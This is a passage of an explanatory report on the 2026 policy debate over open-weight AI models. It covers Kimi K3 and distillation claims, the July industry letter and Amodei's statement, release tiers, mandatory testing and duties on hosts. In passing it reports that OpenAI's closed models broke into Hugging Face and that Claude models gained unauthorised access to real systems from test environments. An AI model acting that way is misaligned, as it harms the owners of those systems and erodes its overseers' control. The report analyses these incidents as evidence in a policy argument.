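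These choices may also reflect commercial interests, since a company that withholds weights can charge for access. If the companies that published weights only trained their models to refuse, anyone with a few thousand dollars might undo that training.

China has responded to OpenClaw mainly with security advice. In February 2026 its industry ministry warned that badly configured installations could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks. It told organisations to check which installations outsiders could access and to strengthen identity checks, but it did not ban the program. The October draft would also restrict exports of agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure, according to Shivam. That restriction probably would not cover a general framework that anyone can already download.

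### Release tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose common release tiers based on safety tests. Government institutes such as AISI would set the thresholds and testing methods, because formal international standards take too long. They also want to reduce reliance on licences, which are hard to enforce. For example, users in China allegedly put Meta's Llama models to military use despite a ban in the licence.

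National tiers can miss open models released abroad. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Opus 4 might pose a high risk in areas including biological weapons. Özcan and colleagues found that weeks later DeepSeek's open R1 was ahead of Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure weapons risk, so they don't show that R1 was equally dangerous. But a strict American tier would not have covered DeepSeek, and people in the United States could still have downloaded R1.

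The effect of a national tier depends on which country's models lead. A Chinese tier would currently have the largest effect, because Chinese developers publish the strongest weights. China's draft comes close to creating such a tier for cyberattacks. For other risks, it relies mostly on a model's size and rank, so it could restrict a very large but harmless model and miss a small one that is good at biology.

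### Mandatory testing

Amodei suggests mandatory testing as one alternative to a ban on open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment risk is the risk that a model acts against its users' intentions). PPC Land reports that similar industry proposals would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities.

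An open-weight model could fail a test that a closed model of equal ability passes, even under a rule that isn't biased against open models. The developer of a closed model keeps its filters and account checks in place after release, whereas testers of an open-weight model have to assume that someone will remove its refusals.

AISI and CAISI's tests of Kimi K3 show that institutes can test a foreign model before its release, but neither institute could have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights. A mandatory system would need that power. Even then, Moonshot could publish from China unless Chinese law also made release conditional on testing, and American authorities could act only against hosts and users within their jurisdiction. Until testing is global, mandatory tests in one country would mostly restrain its own developers and warn its defenders about foreign models.

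### Duties on hosts

Governments can regulate hosts and data centres more easily than model files, because hosts and data centres have addresses, customers and expensive machines. The order the White House considered would have made hosts liable for security breaches involving Chinese models. Hosts might have responded by adding filters and monitoring, but a cautious host could have dropped the models instead, leaving customers to run them on their own servers without those protections. A duty covering every model above a certain level of ability, whatever its country of origin, would fit the risk better.

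The November rule shows that governments can make data centres check their customers, at least for very large amounts of computing power. To apply such checks to anyone who could run GLM-5.3, governments would have to lower the limit from about 750 chips to about ten. Many ordinary businesses and universities would then have to identify themselves because a few customers might be criminals. Even then, a customer could rent the chips in a country without such checks.

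## How do companies, developers and officials argue about openness?

The American argument over open models intensified after Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 beat the closed models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks and cost much less to use than its American competitors. Demand was so high that within days the company ran short of computing power and had to stop accepting new users, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

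On 17 July Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, posted a long comment on K3. Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, highlighted his view that open release makes AI "ungovernable", but Ball's position was more mixed. He thought K3 was very good and doubted that copying from other models explained its performance. He said he might accept open weights at this level of marginal risk, and was surprised that the Chinese government had accepted them.

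### The distillation dispute

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is much cheaper than building the same ability from scratch. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using it to copy Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He did not object to ordinary distillation, which developers use to make smaller and more efficient models, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*.

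Some public evidence was consistent with this. A screenshot showed K3 identifying itself as Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. The Insider reports that in February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of collecting more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through fake accounts.

This evidence suggests that text written by some version of Claude ended up in K3's training data. It doesn't show that the text came from Fable 5, because the February accusation concerned earlier models. A model could also pick up the name from Claude's answers elsewhere on the internet. One pseudonymous commentator said Moonshot was already testing K3 in April or May, too early for it to have copied Fable 5. That claim is unconfirmed, and even if it is true, a developer can add another model's answers late in training.

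Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said there was no evidence for the distillation claims, and some credited K3's technical innovations. The Chinese government had previously called similar accusations groundless. Even if Moonshot did distil Fable 5, it isn't clear that this was theft. Most AI companies forbid distillation in their terms of service, but legal experts consider it a grey area, according to Fortune (2026).

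Whether a developer copied a rival is a separate question from whether it should publish its weights. A developer can distill a rival's model and keep the result closed, and releasing a model can be dangerous even if its developer copied nothing. But the accusation of copying gave American officials a reason to act against Chinese open models without showing that those models were unsafe.

### The letter and Amodei's statement

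On 24 July Microsoft and 24 other companies and organisations published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which urged Washington not to restrict open models prematurely. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They included the European companies SAP and Siemens, as well as OpenClaw and LangChain, which makes software for building agents.

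Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own position on 27 July.

| Question | The letter | Amodei's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government ban open weights? | No | No. Criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so banning such businesses from using them wouldn't help |
| Can a developer recall them? | No, and altered copies are hard to trace | No, and their use is hard to monitor |
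| Does openness make safeguards easier to build? | Yes, because more people can examine and improve the models | Not necessarily; the opposite is at least as likely |
| How should the law treat distillation? | Protect it as a normal technique and use targeted rules against unlawful copying | Crack down on industrial-scale copying |
| What should decide whether to restrict a model? | "Real and demonstrated harms" | Mandatory tests before release, for all sufficiently capable models |
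| What else should the government do? | Give start-ups and researchers more computing power and shared data | Keep powerful chips out of China |

The two sides disagree about safeguards partly because they mean different things by "easier". Outside researchers who have a model's weights can study its internal activity and try out new protections, and closed developers can use what they learn. Openness therefore helps people invent safeguards, but it doesn't help anyone keep them in place on a copy whose owner wants to remove them. Both sides could be right, since the signatories emphasise research and Amodei emphasises control.

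A deeper difference is who bears the burden of proof. Under the letter's approach, whoever wants a restriction has to show that models have done harm. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* similarly argues that the law should allow powerful open models by default, and that regulators should be able to restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Under Amodei's approach, testers would examine a model before it was released.

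Waiting for demonstrated harm works better for closed models than for open ones, because the evidence about an open model arrives after people have copied it. A regulator that delays a harmless open model can permit it later, although start-ups and researchers can't use it in the meantime. The delay could also last for years if officials kept raising the standard. This asymmetry favours testing before release, at least for models that could do severe harm, but regulators would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

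In the main text of his statement, Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails the tests. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, calls the statement ambiguous because Anthropic praises open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. If developers couldn't publish the weights of a model that failed a cyber test, the testing rule would effectively ban the strongest open models, even though it applied equally to closed ones.

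Much of the statement isn't about openness. Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and security services. Limits on chips and distillation are meant to address that danger and would apply whether or not Chinese companies published their weights.

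### From August to November

OpenAI signed the letter, but its leaders have still warned about open models. On 16 August its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that a model due at the end of the month seemed likely to accelerate cyber threats significantly. He linked to GLM-5.3 without naming it, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. In the same post he admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its own closed models' cyber abilities. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window* reports that he told CNBC the next day that defenders have the upper hand because they can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. His warning is therefore compatible with the letter, whose signatories also admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

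The two camps also agreed that the threat was urgent. On 27 August OpenAI published another letter, which warned that defenders had limited time to prepare for many more AI-enabled attacks. More than 100 organisations signed it, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026).

Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 in late September revived the argument about open weights. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though defenders could benefit too. Tom's Hardware found the result less surprising than Anthropic suggested, since people already share altered open models widely. It also noted that Anthropic had released two new models soon after Amodei called for slower AI development. In August,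 *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* had judged that the model lent credibility to both sides, because Z.ai's delay was an admission that the model could be dangerous but also showed that an open developer could take precautions.

By November officials were arguing less about whether models should be open and more about whose open models Americans should use. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November after he resigned over a personal scandal. Unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* said President Trump and Vice-President Vance had intervened, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models. Days earlier, the Republican chairs of two House committees had urged the administration to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. They also wanted American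 developers of open-weight models to get more computing power.

Around the start of December, Huang told a select committee that open models were important to American leadership and freedom to innovate. He also said that open and closed models should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. Amodei asks for something similar, but wants the tests to be mandatory.

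### What each party stands to gain

Axios observes that how a company earns money is a fairly good guide to its position on openness. Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips. Cloud companies can charge for hosting open models, and start-ups get a cheaper alternative to renting closed ones. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out that Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little by publishing weights, and doing so hurts competitors that charge for access. Cheap open models threaten the margins of Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell that access and are both preparing to list on the stock market.

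American and Chinese officials have interests too, since each side wants businesses around the world to build on its own country's models. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Lichtenberg (2026) remarks in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that Xi and Huang were now making much the same case for openness, Xi for China and Huang for America.

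Revenue doesn't fully explain the companies' positions. OpenAI and Google sell mostly closed models but signed the letter, perhaps because it didn't commit them to anything. Amodei rejected a ban on Chinese models, although he said it would have protected American AI companies from competition.

A company's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false. Anthropic benefits when customers hear that nobody can recall published weights, but this is true, and the signatories of the July letter say so themselves. Nvidia benefits from the story that Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate a break-in, and Hugging Face's own account supports that story. Interests probably affect which facts a company leaves out more than whether its claims are true. The July letter doesn't mention biological weapons, Amodei's main example of misuse, and the main text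 of his statement leaves out that closed models had refused to help Hugging Face that same month.

On 30 August, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned that an "extremely meticulous" article about OpenAI's agents getting out of control would serve a campaign to "shut down open source", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns an OpenAI safety story will be used* (2026). He may have been right about how people would use the article, but that wouldn't make the events in it any less real or relevant to policy.

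### Views from outside the large companies

Some supporters of openness care more about freedom than about security. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that restrictions threaten innovation and liberty, and that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Alexander similarly argues that individuals can truly own an AI only if they have its weights.

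These arguments don't require open models to be safer than closed ones. A person could accept that publishing weights helps some criminals and still prefer that to letting a few companies decide what everyone may do with AI. The July letter combines these arguments with the claim that openness improves security. Evidence against that claim weakens only part of the case for openness, though the combination can make it seem to weaken the whole case.

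Supporters of openness sometimes suspect AI safety advocates of leading the opposition. Alexander, who counts himself among those advocates, says that he and most safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral. He doubts that open weights will be sustainable in the long run but would rather wait for this to become clear than spend political effort on a ban. Others are more opposed. *AI #179 Part 2*, a newsletter from thezvi, calls open-weight frontier models "unsafe" in a section heading and adds that "nothing can fix this". It argues that no law can deal with catastrophic risks while letting anyone publish any open model under any circumstances.

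Willison, who maintains open source software, thought it reasonable to worry about restrictions after what happened to Fable 5, but the letter's defence of distillation surprised him. In Europe, Petropoulos and colleagues complain that governments from Brussels to Beijing promote open AI while leaving its risks largely unaddressed.

Su's article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (2026), contrasted an American industry that wanted openness with a government that sought containment. The contrast with China weakened in October, when Chinese ministries proposed licences for exporting China's strongest models.

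### Where the arguments go wrong

Many people on both sides treat model weights and agent frameworks as the same kind of thing. Lichtenberg summarises the July letter as claiming that open models let more researchers "audit code and patch vulnerabilities". That fits an agent framework like OpenClaw, whose code outsiders did audit, but not Kimi K3's weights, which contain no written instructions to audit. Because of this confusion, a company could ban Chinese weights in response to reports about OpenClaw but keep running OpenClaw with a closed American model, where a malicious skill would be just as dangerous.

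Critics of open models often compare them with an ideal closed model whose safeguards always work. A closed model "can be patched, monitored, and switched off", as NDTV writes, but its provider has to notice a problem first. OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic then found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems from badly configured test environments, according to Asianet Newsable.

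Those failures happened in the companies' own tests, so they are weak evidence about how well filters stop paying customers from misusing a model. They do show that a developer can lose control of a model even when it holds the only copy. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, cited such break-ins by closed models in support of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, according to his office. If the bill applied to published weights, developers couldn't comply, so a rule prompted by failures of closed models could burden open models the most.

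Another mistake is to infer real attacks from test scores. A source quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert*, an article about how well GLM-5.2 finds bugs, said that such models extend the ability to exploit flaws to "all types of hackers". But finding a bug is only one step in an attack, and GLM-5.2 never built a complete exploit in the official tests. Tom's Hardware makes the opposite inference, from attacks to models, when it says that the dangers of open models "can clearly be seen" in the rise of AI-assisted breaches. Criminals have also used closed models, which could account for the rise, so it doesn't show what open models contributed.

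Others infer safety from a lack of reported harm. The Cato Institute writes that the greater risk from open source AI right now "is not a security risk" but gives no evidence about attacks. A lack of documented attacks would only weakly support that claim, because attacks that use privately run models are hard to trace.

By 2024, researchers at Princeton and Stanford had reviewed the evidence and found very little to suggest that open language models helped bad actors more than closed models or ordinary tools did, according to Princeton Engineering (2024). They criticised a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that counted biological information from an open model as a risk without checking whether people could find it online. When the research institute RAND and OpenAI made that comparison, people who used language models did not do significantly better than those who used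 only the internet, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research. Comparing models with existing tools is still a sound method, but these results apply to models that are more than two years old. They also don't prove that the models added no risk, since a study can miss a small effect.

### How developers and officials weigh evidence

Developers who argue in issue trackers usually have something specific to check. When Anthropic's scanner reported 45 claimed vulnerabilities to curl, the maintainers could examine the code and reject some of the claims, and others could check the same lines and disagree. On the mailing list where Lang and Stanley debated flaws found with AI, people making proposals could draw on what maintainers had seen in their own projects. Code and project experience are good grounds for deciding whether a bug is real or how to handle a report,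 but they can't settle whether a laboratory should publish a model.

Developers and commentators speculate more when they discuss legislation. In July two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on safety duties for advanced AI. The first analysis that thezvi saw concluded that the bill wouldn't kill open source, but opposed it anyway because a regulator could later change the thresholds. That possibility is worth considering, but the same objection applies to almost any law that gives a regulator discretion.

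Officials collect evidence through public comments, private meetings and commissioned tests. China invited comments on its draft export controls for about a month. In Washington, large companies have much more direct access than individual maintainers. Huang could make his case to the administration and Congress himself, whereas OpenClaw was one of more than 200 signatories to a letter. The Linux Foundation, which hosts MCP and signed the letter in July, gives some shared projects a larger voice, though many of its members are large companies.

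The evidence that reaches officials is also mostly about models. CAISI tests how well open-weight models perform and how easily people can misuse them, so the government has figures from a source that sells neither chips nor models. The hundreds of public security advisories about OpenClaw are just as relevant to the safety of agents, but neither the July letter nor the main text of Amodei's statement mentions agent frameworks. The measures under discussion in Washington in November, such as making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, wouldn't fix any of the flaws described in those advisories.

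Reports differ on how the American government will treat open-weight models. In August, Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* reported that the White House planned to include these models in its AI framework once they reached the cyber ability of Mythos. But in November, The Straits Times reported that the administration had told leading developers over the summer that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. If the later report is right, the strongest American open models could come out without the kind of government testing that Amodei wants, and officials would have less evidence for judging either side's claims.
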